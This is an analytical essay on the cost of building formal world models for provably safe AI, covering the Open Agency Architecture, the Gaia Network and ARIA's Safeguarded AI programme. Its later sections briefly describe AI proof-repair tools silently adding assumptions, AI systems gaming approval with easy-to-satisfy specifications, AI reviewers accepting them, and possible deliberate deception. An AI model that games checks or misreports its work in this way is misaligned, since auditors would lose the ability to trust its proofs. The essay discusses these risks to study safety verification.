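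The European Union's Destination Earth programme is building digital twins of the planet. The EU allocated over €150 million to its first phase, which ran from late 2021 to mid-2024. Its global climate models have a grid spacing of about 5 kilometres and run on public supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland, which has its own budget of over €200 million. Much of the expense comes from resolution, since halving the cell width multiplies the computation by up to 16. How strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide is still uncertain, even with finer grids. In the latest international comparison, which mostly used coarser models, estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C.

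### Three ways to model an economy

Input-output models are the simplest way to cover a whole economy. Let d be the list of what final customers buy from each industry, and let A record how much each industry needs from every other to make one unit of output. Total output x then satisfies

x = Ax + d

The most detailed American table covers 405 industries, so A has about 164,000 entries, and a laptop can solve the equation in under a second. Collecting the data takes far more work than the calculation, and the United States did not publish its detailed table for 2017 until 2023. The model assumes that firms always use inputs in the same proportions, even when one of them runs out.

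Central banks mostly use models with far fewer parts. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published a well-known example in 2007 that describes the American economy with seven data series, including output, wages and inflation. Forecasts remain rough whatever the model. The Federal Reserve reports that past forecasts of economic growth a year or two ahead typically missed by roughly two percentage points. It expects actual growth to miss the forecast by more than that about three times in ten.

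Agent-based models instead simulate individual households and firms that follow simple rules. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2023), by Sebastian Poledna and colleagues, describes such a model of Austria. The model uses national accounts, input-output tables, census data and business records, and its forecasts are competitive with those of standard statistical and central-bank models. The Bank of Canada has a similar model called CANVAS, which drops the usual assumption that people form perfectly rational expectations. In its developers' tests, its forecasts were also competitive with those of standard models.

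Adding thousands or millions of agents has therefore brought accuracy up to about the level of models with a handful of variables. The extra detail is more useful for questions that small models can't express, such as which industries a lockdown would hurt most.

### Breadth and detail

The work needed to build these models depends much more on detail than on breadth. An economy contains factories and power grids, yet four authors could build the Austrian model because it represents a whole bottling plant as one agent that hires workers, buys inputs and sets a price. The model leaves out equipment such as the rinse tank. Describing every machine in every plant would take the 4,000 person-years of the running example, even without interfaces.

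Researchers also simplify models of power grids. PyPSA-Eur, an open model of the European transmission network, contains roughly 3,600 substations. Researchers who use it to plan new power stations usually merge these into a few hundred points or fewer, because finding the cheapest plan for the full network takes too much computation.

The four models can't provide a value for the scaling exponent g, because no two describe the same kind of system at different widths. They suggest only that people have so far made wide models practical by leaving things out. Such omissions are acceptable in a forecast, whose users can allow for some error, but a safety proof has to bound the effect of everything the modeller leaves out.

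None of these models is a sound overapproximation. The western grid model excluded a blackout that happened, the Federal Reserve's error range excludes about 30 percent of outcomes, and a climate simulation gives one possible history of the weather instead of limits on all possible histories. Building these models took authoring, data and computation to produce a best estimate. A formal version would also require finding bounds, proving them and auditing every assumption, so the resources used for existing models are at best a partial guide to what it would need.

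### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple proposed a much wider model before he wrote ARIA's first thesis. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which he published as davidad, describes an AI system that would help end the period in which someone might build a catastrophically dangerous AI. As in guaranteed safe AI, a program would check the system's plans against a formal world model before anyone carried them out. Since the plans could affect almost anything, the model would have to cover every process through which they might cause a catastrophe.

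Kolly and Segerie explained the proposal in a 2023 post that davidad proofread. They compare the model to a combination of Google Earth, the video game Grand Theft Auto IV and the rocket simulator Kerbal Space Program. Work on the model would go roughly as follows:

1. AI systems called modellers turn existing science into pieces of a formal model.
2. Human experts review every line. Each change is small enough for one expert in the relevant field to understand.
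3. A version-control system, similar to those programmers use, records who approved each change and where experts disagree.
4. When the model gains new concepts, people update the safety requirements that they wrote using the old ones.

The fourth step is maintenance, which the running example doesn't include. If someone replaces "water temperature" in the plant model with separate temperatures for the top and bottom of the tank, every specification that mentions the old variable needs rechecking.

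The model would keep competing theories instead of choosing among them. It would describe uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, and a plan would have to be safe under even the worst one. The heater's chance of failing, which lay between 0.5 and 1.5 percent depending on the season, is a small example of such a set. Kolly and Segerie use a newer theory called infra-Bayesianism for this. They report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, claims only three people in the world fully understand her series of articles on it, which would severely limit who could audit the model. However, davidad explains that he mostly needs the older, simpler idea of sets of distributions, which several mathematicians discovered independently.

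#### How it would limit detail

The proposal avoids simulating everything at the finest scale. In Kolly and Segerie's example, a model of a room where a robot works can usually ignore molecules, but if someone is doing a chemistry experiment there, the model has to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Narrow AI systems would train in detailed simulations of small parts of the world, while the system that directs them would use a coarser model of the whole.

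In a reply about the explanatory post *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, one of its co-authors guessed that davidad would consider a coarse description of politics and economics sufficient, without simulating millions of people. The reasoning was that the safety requirements would mostly forbid direct physical harm, such as injuring people or removing the oxygen they breathe, so physics and chemistry would need more detail. The co-author remained sceptical without a mathematical definition of the boundaries that the AI must respect. A plan can also hurt people through a bank run or a shortage of medicine, and a coarse model would have to bound those effects too.

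Time limits would also reduce the required fidelity. Kolly and Segerie suggest that the directing system might run for a week before people decide whether to continue. For the plant controller in the first section, the same 99 percent guarantee over a week allows a model error of about one in a million per step. The original proposal considers a limit of decades, and over 20 years the permitted error would be about a thousand times smaller.

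### Estimates of money and time

According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad thought the project would be among humanity's largest scientific efforts but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, spent 4 to 5 billion Swiss francs on it. Kolly and Segerie don't estimate how many staff the project would need, but if a person-year costs 100,000 francs, 4.5 billion francs would pay for 45,000 person-years.

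In the running example, that is enough to write the economy's 200,000 modules only if g is at most about 1.26. The estimates of 1.15 to 1.2 from trade records are below this limit. But the budget would also have to cover data, validation and the other sciences in the model, which leaves little room for error in the exponent.

The original proposal also compares human review of the model to code review at Google, where, according to davidad, at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. If there are 3 billion lines and a reviewer reads 200 an hour, three reviews of every line take 45 million hours, or 22,500 person-years, which is half the labor the collider's budget would buy. At the seL4 team's rate of 14 verified lines per person-week, writing and proving the same amount of code would take more than 4 million person-years. The proposal is affordable only if machines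 do nearly all of the work other than reviewing. A line of a world model may take longer to review than a line of code, because the reviewer has to judge whether it is true of the world.

Kolly and Segerie are more optimistic. They think an AI system that could quickly write a game like Microsoft Flight Simulator could probably also extract the necessary knowledge from 2 million scientific papers, only a few of which contain crucial information. Reading the papers would indeed be a small part of the work, since at an hour each it would take people 1,000 person-years. But a flight simulator only has to seem realistic to its players, and nobody checks whether its errors could make an unsafe plan look safe.

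#### The schedule and what happened

The 2023 roadmap called for the first research projects that year, commitments from AI companies by 2025 or at the latest 2028, and an international consortium by 2029. One commenter on the post thought the necessary simulation would take "closer to 60 years than 6", but gave no calculation.

In a later review, one of the co-authors noted that davidad had received $74 million over four years for his ARIA programme. This is less than 2 percent of the collider's cost. The plan had advanced further politically than expected, but most of the early technical projects were missing, including a toy version of the planned model for the video game Super Mario and a subsequent application to electricity grids. The co-author gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such approaches more strongly to policymakers.

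The original post now begins with a note that the ARIA thesis has largely replaced it. In that thesis, Dalrymple supposes that people currently expect AI with quantitative safety guarantees to need 30 years of research before it could protect humanity from rogue AI. After a successful programme, they might expect 13 years, while he puts the real figure at 10. These numbers are assumptions in a simple model of whether rival AI developers would cooperate, and no record of past projects supports them.

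The thesis also replaces a single large modelling effort with demonstrations in separate domains. *Roadmap for a Collaborative Prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (2023), by Turan, Collins and colleagues, had already proposed starting with smaller applications that institutions could soon use for their own decisions. A team that recorded its costs in several such applications could find out whether the second model cost less than the first. With one model of everything, a team could not make this comparison until it had spent most of the money.

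### Objections to the world simulation

Kolly and Segerie write that the model would need "only" quantum chemistry and the larger scales above it, because a cautious AI could avoid experiments in more exotic physics. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry objected to the word "only". Simulating how atoms move in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and such simulations still can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. A cube a thousand times wider, about the width of a bacterium, would need a billion times as much computation even if the work grew only in proportion to volume.

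Another commenter replied that an advanced AI would develop a specialised model for chemistry, like DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Predictions could then take much less computation, but a proof would still need a limit on the model's error.

Computer security raises a similar problem. One critic asked whether the model would have to include every undiscovered flaw in the world's software, and whether people would therefore need formally verified computers. The reply was that the model could be conservative and reject any action it can't show to be harmless, which avoids having to list the flaws. But the AI system could then do little with ordinary computers, because almost any message sent to one might trigger an undiscovered flaw.

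A third critic doubted that the method could produce even a provably safe factory that makes robots, which they considered a minimum for a useful system. This objection concerns the narrowest of the four widths in the table, and a team could test it for far less than the price of a collider.

Upkeep may be the most serious difficulty. Another commenter pointed out that each new scientific finding could invalidate the model and the policy trained on it. If the full model changed every week and training and checking a policy took a month, the policy would always be several versions behind. Compositional growth would solve this if most changes left the existing proofs intact, but training a policy on the whole model is harder to divide into modules.

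### The Gaia Network

The Gaia Network is a proposal to reach the same goal by having many people build small models for their own use and gradually connect them, instead of organising one large project. The proposal compares the network to the World Wide Web, with probabilistic causal models in place of pages.

Each model describes a specific target, such as one farm. A machine-readable description lists the data the model receives, any equipment it controls and how both relate to its variables. A bottling plant's model might pass the plant's expected output to a supermarket's model, which would use it to plan deliveries. Several models can describe the same target, and users choose the one whose predictions work best for them.

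The network would also measure the value of information in a common unit, called free energy. Roughly, a model has low free energy if it predicts observations well without being more complicated than necessary. If the plant's data reduce the free energy of the supermarket's model, the size of the reduction measures how much the supermarket has learned. The designers hope that agents could use this measure to set prices for data and models. They acknowledge that this needs more work, because information that improves one model may not be worth the same to another.

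The company Digital Gaia built a prototype in the first half of 2023 with partners that included Savimbo, a conservation organisation in Colombia. Each node covered one plot of land. It selected a suitable model, combined satellite images with reports from the people working there, and predicted the future condition of the land. Nodes shared their results, so measurements on one farm could improve estimates for the next. The language model GPT-4 helped to turn scientific papers and experts' knowledge into the underlying model.

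The designers say users liked the pilot enough to keep asking for a finished product, but there was no money to build one. The pilot left out the pricing system and the methods for judging whom to trust. The pilot is some evidence that connected models can be useful within one field, but not that firms in different fields would pay each other to connect theirs.

#### What it gives up

The Gaia Network would cost less than the Open Agency Architecture, partly because it would offer weaker guarantees. Its models would at first use approximate statistics, with no proof that the world stays within their predictions. The designers would add sets of probability distributions once suitable software exists. They argue that even without these sets, a working network would be far better than today's scattered risk assessments.

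Competition between models doesn't necessarily produce the bounds a proof needs. The unsound heater model, which gives a 1 percent chance of failure all year, can predict well on average. The sound model gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 percent, so users have no single prediction to compare. Users who pick the most accurate forecast may therefore not choose the sound model.

The designers also argue that the network would correct itself. Nobody could delete the good models, so bad ones would only add noise, and users would learn which sources to trust. They call this argument heuristic. It is stronger for quantities that people observe often, such as crop yields, than for rare failures, where an error can go unnoticed for years.

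### Who pays for interfaces and upkeep

The Open Agency Architecture proposes central funding for interfaces. A consortium would pay for the common language and the version-control system, and AI modellers would connect the pieces. ARIA's thesis keeps part of this arrangement. It proposes public money for a platform on which models from different fields can work together, with separate teams for the applications. A central budget can cover an interface that matters only for safety, but the budget has to last as long as the model does. The Open Agency Architecture doesn't identify who would fund upkeep after the consortium's first years.

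In the Gaia Network, a model's users would pay for it. They would have a reason to keep it current, since a farmer with an outdated model makes worse decisions. The designers doubt that CERN's way of organising scientific collaboration could grow a thousandfold without breaking down, and they are unsure how the Open Agency Architecture would fit into a market economy.

Markets can also leave valuable interfaces unbuilt. Suppose an interface between the bottling plant and its cap supplier takes ten days of work and saves each firm six. Neither firm would gain by building it alone, but both would gain if they split the work evenly. Now suppose the interface saves each firm only one day and mainly helps prove that the region never runs out of drinking water. The firms have no reason to build it, although thousands of residents would benefit. Putting a price on information would change this only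 if a government or an insurer bought it on the residents' behalf.

The network would be hardest to finance at the start. Suppose joining takes a firm ten days of work, and each trading partner already on the network saves it half a day. A firm with 36 partners, the average in the Italian invoice data, breaks even when 20 of them have joined. If only a tenth have joined, it saves less than two days. One designer acknowledged that joining would bring little or no benefit while the network had few models, and expected firms to build separate tools first and connect them later. In the discussion of *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024), a designer also agreed with a reader that success and uptake by human developers were unlikely, although near-human-level AI could make joining much easier.

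Today's wide models rely on compulsory data collection, which neither proposal includes. North American reliability rules require the owners of power stations and lines to submit data for grid models at least every 13 months, and planners must compare the models with real events at least every two years. Statistical offices can legally require firms to answer the surveys behind input-output tables. Weather services share core observations free of charge under an international agreement. Modellers therefore don't pay the full cost of much of their data, and a budget such as Destination Earth's leaves most of that cost out.

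## How AI modelling tools change the cost

Most plans for wide formal models rely on AI to do much of the work. AI could reduce the work needed for each module, which would lower the constant a in cost = a × Nᵍ. It could also make the total work grow more slowly with breadth, which would lower the exponent g.

When AI speeds up all the work equally, it reduces total labour by the same factor at every breadth. If g is 2, a hundredfold reduction takes the economy model from 40 million person-years to 400,000, which is what it would take without AI if g were 1.5. Lowering g saves more as breadth grows. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.2 saves nothing for a single plant, but it takes the economy model from 400,000 person-years to 25,000. If the labour budget is fixed and AI reduces the labour needed by a factor of c, engineers can cover c^(1/g) times as many modules. With a hundredfold reduction, they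 can cover 100 times as many if g is 1, about 22 times as many if g is 1.5, and 10 times as many if g is 2.

Nearly all published results are about price, because researchers test AI on many tasks of similar size. AI might also lower g by finding contracts that keep statements small, or library components that people would overlook.

Computers can also make fast-growing work affordable without changing its exponent, even when the work would be infeasible for people. Rechecking the whole economy model each time someone adds a module takes about 20 billion module checks. At 10.5 seconds each, the Lean average in SWE-Proof, the checks take 58 million hours of computing, which costs about $3 million at 5 cents an hour. If one check in 1,000 finds a broken proof, and an AI repairs each one for a dollar, the repairs add $20 million. Both prices are assumptions, and real modules may take longer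 to check.

### Translating text into formal statements

Much of what engineers know exists only as text. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals gives the example of processors, whose manufacturers typically describe the instructions in prose documents hundreds of pages long. Some ambiguities in these documents become apparent only when two implementations behave differently.

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu et al., 2022) reported that a language model translated 25 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems perfectly into Isabelle. StepFun-Formalizer, a 2025 model trained for such translation, correctly translated 41 percent of one set of problems into Lean on its first attempt, and 27 percent of a harder set. Its developers counted a translation as correct if a program could show that it was equivalent to a reference statement. This scoring works only in tests,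 because nobody has a reference statement for a new factory.

Bug reports are closer to what a modeller would start from. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications from the bug reports in SWE-Proof, the share that passed the audit by Ma and colleagues ranged from 46 percent in Nagini to 61 percent in Lean. Specifications also failed more often when Claude misjudged the task. In a separate run where it wrote both a specification and a repair, the audit rejected 92 percent of the specifications paired with failed repairs and 51 percent of those paired with successful ones.

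### Writing models as programs

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, learns a world model as a Python program. An agent acts in a simple environment, such as a box-pushing puzzle, and a language model writes a program that predicts the result of each action. When a prediction is wrong, the language model revises the program. This takes far fewer moves than training a neural network by trial and error.

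WorldCoder's program has to fit everything the agent has seen and imply that some plan earns a reward, which encourages the agent to try that plan. A safety model needs the opposite bias, because a sound overapproximation also has to allow bad outcomes where observations are missing.

PoE-World (2025), a successor, combines many small programs that each describe one rule. This structure resembles compositional growth, since adding a rule doesn't require rewriting the old ones. PoE-World learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few observations. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues had Google's Gemini write programs that model ten games, based on the games' rules and records of play. In nine of the ten games, a search program that planned with these models did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly.

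AI can now write much longer programs than these games require. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But in all these cases the original was itself a program, so an exact copy was possible and easy to check. A bottling plant has no such program to copy, and none of these methods proves that its model covers everything the original can do.

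### Writing and repairing proofs

AI has improved fastest at proofs. On miniF2F, a set of competition maths problems written in formal languages, the best success rate rose from 26 to 63 percent over about a year, ending in early 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 89 percent in April 2025.

AI tools have also become better at proving programs correct. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, in which language models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Several generations of models have come out since, so these rates are probably out of date. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8, given a correct specification, produced a working and verified repair for 94 to 95 percent of their 500 bugs, depending on the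 tool. These tasks differ from those in the 2025 benchmark, so the two sets of figures don't measure a trend.

Repairing proofs matters as much as writing new ones for a model that changes every week. Brugger and colleagues found no mature solution for proof maintenance, which the verification practitioners they interviewed described as a major barrier. Language models can use a failed proof and its error message to write a better proof, as a system called Baldur did in 2023. AI agents are testing the same idea on a larger scale by maintaining the 211 projects in Ilin's Lean Pool. However, a repair program can restore a proof by adding an assumption without reporting it, so someone still has to check that the claim and its assumptions haven't changed.

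The practitioners also had mixed feelings about automation, which saved them effort but gave them less control over the proof. Ten of the 29 cited the balance of costs and benefits as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". AI could make verification worth its cost for small pieces of critical software well before it makes a model of an economy affordable.

### ARIA's change of course

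ARIA said that one of its three technical areas aimed to use frontier AI to help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world dynamics, and to train autonomous systems that a program could verify. It originally planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for this work, and offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

In November 2025, the agency cancelled the area before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would arrive without its help, and that it would probably have selected none of the teams. The £18 million went instead to tooling, such as the languages, databases and interfaces that AI agents and people would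 use to build formal models.

ARIA then changed its applications and dropped the second phase of a call for projects in physical domains such as energy and supply chains, although projects already under way could finish. In one of these projects, much of the work happened away from a computer. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of models of the processes they described.

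The new focus is cybersecurity, where AI has made the need more urgent. ARIA's call reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* argues that finding and patching bugs faster doesn't solve the problem, because better bug-finding models help attackers about as much as defenders. A proof can instead rule out a whole class of bugs.

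Cybersecurity also needs a much smaller world model. The call covers only attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", leaving out those that rely on tricked employees, badly configured systems or physical tampering. It cites estimates that the attacks it covers make up 30 to 40 percent of the total cost. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations and water plants. Success would be good evidence about the cost of proofs, but weak evidence about the cost of modelling the plants behind the firewall.

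Proof effort scales poorly with system size, and in the May 2026 thesis Ammann bets that AI tools will change this. She suggests that proofs about climate models and models of whole economies may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a considerably weaker goal, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

#### What the new projects could measure

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of production-grade software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. No results were public in October 2026, and ARIA had planned for the first projects to start only that September.

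The call describes teams of two to four people working in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, a separate group attacks it for a week, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. The call puts average computing costs at up to £200,000 per cycle.

That budget gives a rough idea of what AI-assisted proof costs. Suppose a team has three people who each cost £125,000 a year. Their wages for eight weeks are £60,000, less than a third of the computing allowance. At the seL4 team's rate of 14 lines per person-week, they would verify about 250 lines in the six building weeks, at about £180 per line in wages. If AI helped them verify 2,500 lines, they would be ten times as productive. But if they also spent the whole allowance, each line would cost about £100, more than half the cost without AI.

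Computing may get cheaper, and later cycles may aim at larger components. If ARIA publishes each component's size, hours and computing costs, researchers could use the data to check whether AI lowers g as well as the price.

### The limit set by audit

AI can't reduce the total cost below the cost of the work that people still do. If that work is a share s of the original cost and AI makes everything else c times cheaper, the new cost as a share of the old is

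s + (1 − s) / c

Suppose human audit is 20 percent of the labour. If AI tools cut the rest by a factor of 10, the total falls by a factor of 3.6, and if they cut it by a factor of 100, the total falls by a factor of 4.8. Even if they eliminate the rest, the total falls only by a factor of 5, so an economy model that would have taken 25,000 person-years still needs 5,000 person-years of audit.

From then on, the total grows as fast as the audit does. Suppose audit takes 20 percent of the work of modelling the bottling plant and grows with an exponent of 1.5, while everything else grows with an exponent of 1.2. In a model of the economy, audit then takes about 80,000 person-years and everything else about 20,000. Eliminating all the work except audit would save 80 percent of the total for the plant but only 20 percent for the economy. A pilot in one factory could therefore lead people to greatly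 overestimate how much work AI would save in a wider model.

Nobody has measured the exponent for audit, but it depends on whether people can review assumptions one at a time. The table uses hypothetical figures: five assumptions per module, 15 minutes to review each assumption, and one minute per pair to check whether they conflict or share a cause of failure. A person-year is 2,000 hours.

| | Assumptions | Each one alone | Pairs, if each interacts with ten others | All pairs |
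|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling plant | 100 | 25 hours | 8 hours | 83 hours |
| Supply chain | 10,000 | 1.3 person-years | 0.4 person-years | 420 person-years |
| Economy | 1 million | 125 person-years | 42 person-years | 4.2 million person-years |

If interactions are sparse, auditing the economy takes about 170 person-years, which a government could easily afford. But reviewers have to know which pairs interact before they can skip the rest. For example, two heaters in different cities may be related because they use the same faulty thermostat model, and reviewers who don't know this could wrongly skip the pair.

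The table also leaves out the search for missing assumptions, which were the most common kind of mistake in Claude Opus 4.8's specifications. A reviewer can't find them just by reading the list of assumptions more carefully. The reviewer has to know the plant well enough to notice, for example, that the model omits the forklift.

### Counterexamples, summaries and AI reviewers

Ammann wants tools that direct auditors to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ma and colleagues built something similar for software. For each axiom about existing code, an AI agent wrote a program that ran the real function on random inputs and deliberately difficult ones. If any run violated the axiom, it was sent back for revision. An auditor can check a counterexample by running the function, without having to trust the AI that found it.

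In a factory, a counterexample proposed by an AI often still has to be confirmed. If the AI suggests that a stuck valve could warm the rinse tank by 10 degrees in a minute, an engineer might have to inspect the valve. Failing to find a counterexample is also limited evidence. By the rule of three, 100,000 random tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 100,000, and the tests may never generate some unusual inputs.

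Summaries save reading time but can hide important details. Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair code using either a formal specification or one in structured English. With the English version, 98 percent of its repairs passed the project's tests, but only 80 percent survived a further search for inputs that made them behave wrongly. With formal specifications, almost every repair that passed the tests also survived verification. The experiment tested an AI programmer rather than a human auditor, but a person who approves a model after reading an English summary probably faces the same risk.

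Suppose AI tools flag 5 percent of a model's assumptions for human review, and the flags include 90 percent of the false ones. People then review 50,000 of the economy model's million assumptions, which takes about 6 person-years instead of 125. But if 1 percent of all assumptions are false, 1,000 false ones remain, and each could invalidate any proof that relies on it. In the plant model, the expected number remaining is 0.1. To get the economy model down to that number, the tools would have to miss only 0.001 percent of false assumptions instead of 10 percent.

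Handing the whole review to AI would remove the limit on savings but weaken the check. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors independently, a majority vote misses 2.8 percent. If they are copies of one model and miss the same errors, the vote still misses 10 percent. Ma and colleagues used panels of AI auditors because they could not feasibly check everything by hand at their scale, and they describe the verdicts on specifications as "evidence rather than proof". The instances they inspected by hand were correct.

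An AI trained to get approval for finished proofs could learn to write specifications that are easy to satisfy, and an AI reviewer trained the same way might accept them. Ammann opposes fully automating the modelling because it would expose people to the AI's mistakes and possibly to deliberate deception. She would instead use narrow AI systems to assist human experts, and keep the models readable enough for people to audit. This preserves the value of the audit, but people must still spend time and effort on it.

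### Measurement stays slow

AI modelling tools don't shorten the time needed to observe physical processes, such as a heater wearing out. The calculation for the bottling plant required 11 years of records without an error, and collecting them would take just as long even if an AI wrote the whole model in an afternoon.

Measurement can also make up most of the remaining work. In the library example, building the components for the economy takes 4,000 person-weeks and fitting them to individual plants takes 20,000. If AI did all the work of building the library but engineers still had to visit every plant to measure its heaters and pumps, total labour would fall by only a sixth.

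AI can reduce the number of measurements needed by choosing the most useful ones. Dann and colleagues, for example, collected data where their simulator was most misleading. AI can also read maintenance logs that nobody has time to read, or look for a physical argument that could replace years of trials. These savings are largest where firms already record what happens, and smallest for rare failures and customers' reactions to untried policies.

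### Whether the help comes in time

Ammann expects AI to remove most of the labour in formal modelling. She expects an assistant for mathematical models to work much like the assistants programmers already use, drafting parts of a model, suggesting changes, and producing examples that reveal gaps. She pointed to WorldCoder as evidence that AI's ability to build models was emerging even without large investments. She also argues that finding models and proofs suits learning and search, the two methods that improve most reliably with more computing power.

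Dalrymple adds a reason to expect further progress. AI companies want difficult training tasks with feedback that a model can't easily cheat. A proof checker provides such feedback because a proof, unlike a test, has to cover every case. If companies train their models with ARIA's tools, the next models will be better at using those tools.

One partly sympathetic critic doubted that this would matter, arguing that most of the wider plans would work only with AI so capable that the plans would no longer be relevant. An AI that could write a correct model of an economy could probably also do much of the harm the model was supposed to prevent, and its developers might release it before anyone had finished the audit.

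Ammann replies that the necessary skills extend the coding and mathematics skills that AI was already gaining step by step, so they don't imply a sudden jump to overwhelming ability. The later results on proofs support her. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the commercial model Claude Opus 4.8 could write most of the proofs once it had a correct specification. The results on specifications support her much less, since many of the specifications left out required behaviour.

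ARIA's own history partly supports the critic. The original programme hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, but the AI arrived before the safeguards. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. ARIA had also thought companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and says events have proved this wrong.

The timing depends on what people want to model. A team can specify, verify and attack a firewall within one eight-week cycle, and every improvement in AI proof-writing shortens the work. A team modelling a supply chain also has to wait for interviews, measurements and years of failure records, so faster proofs would speed up its work much less.
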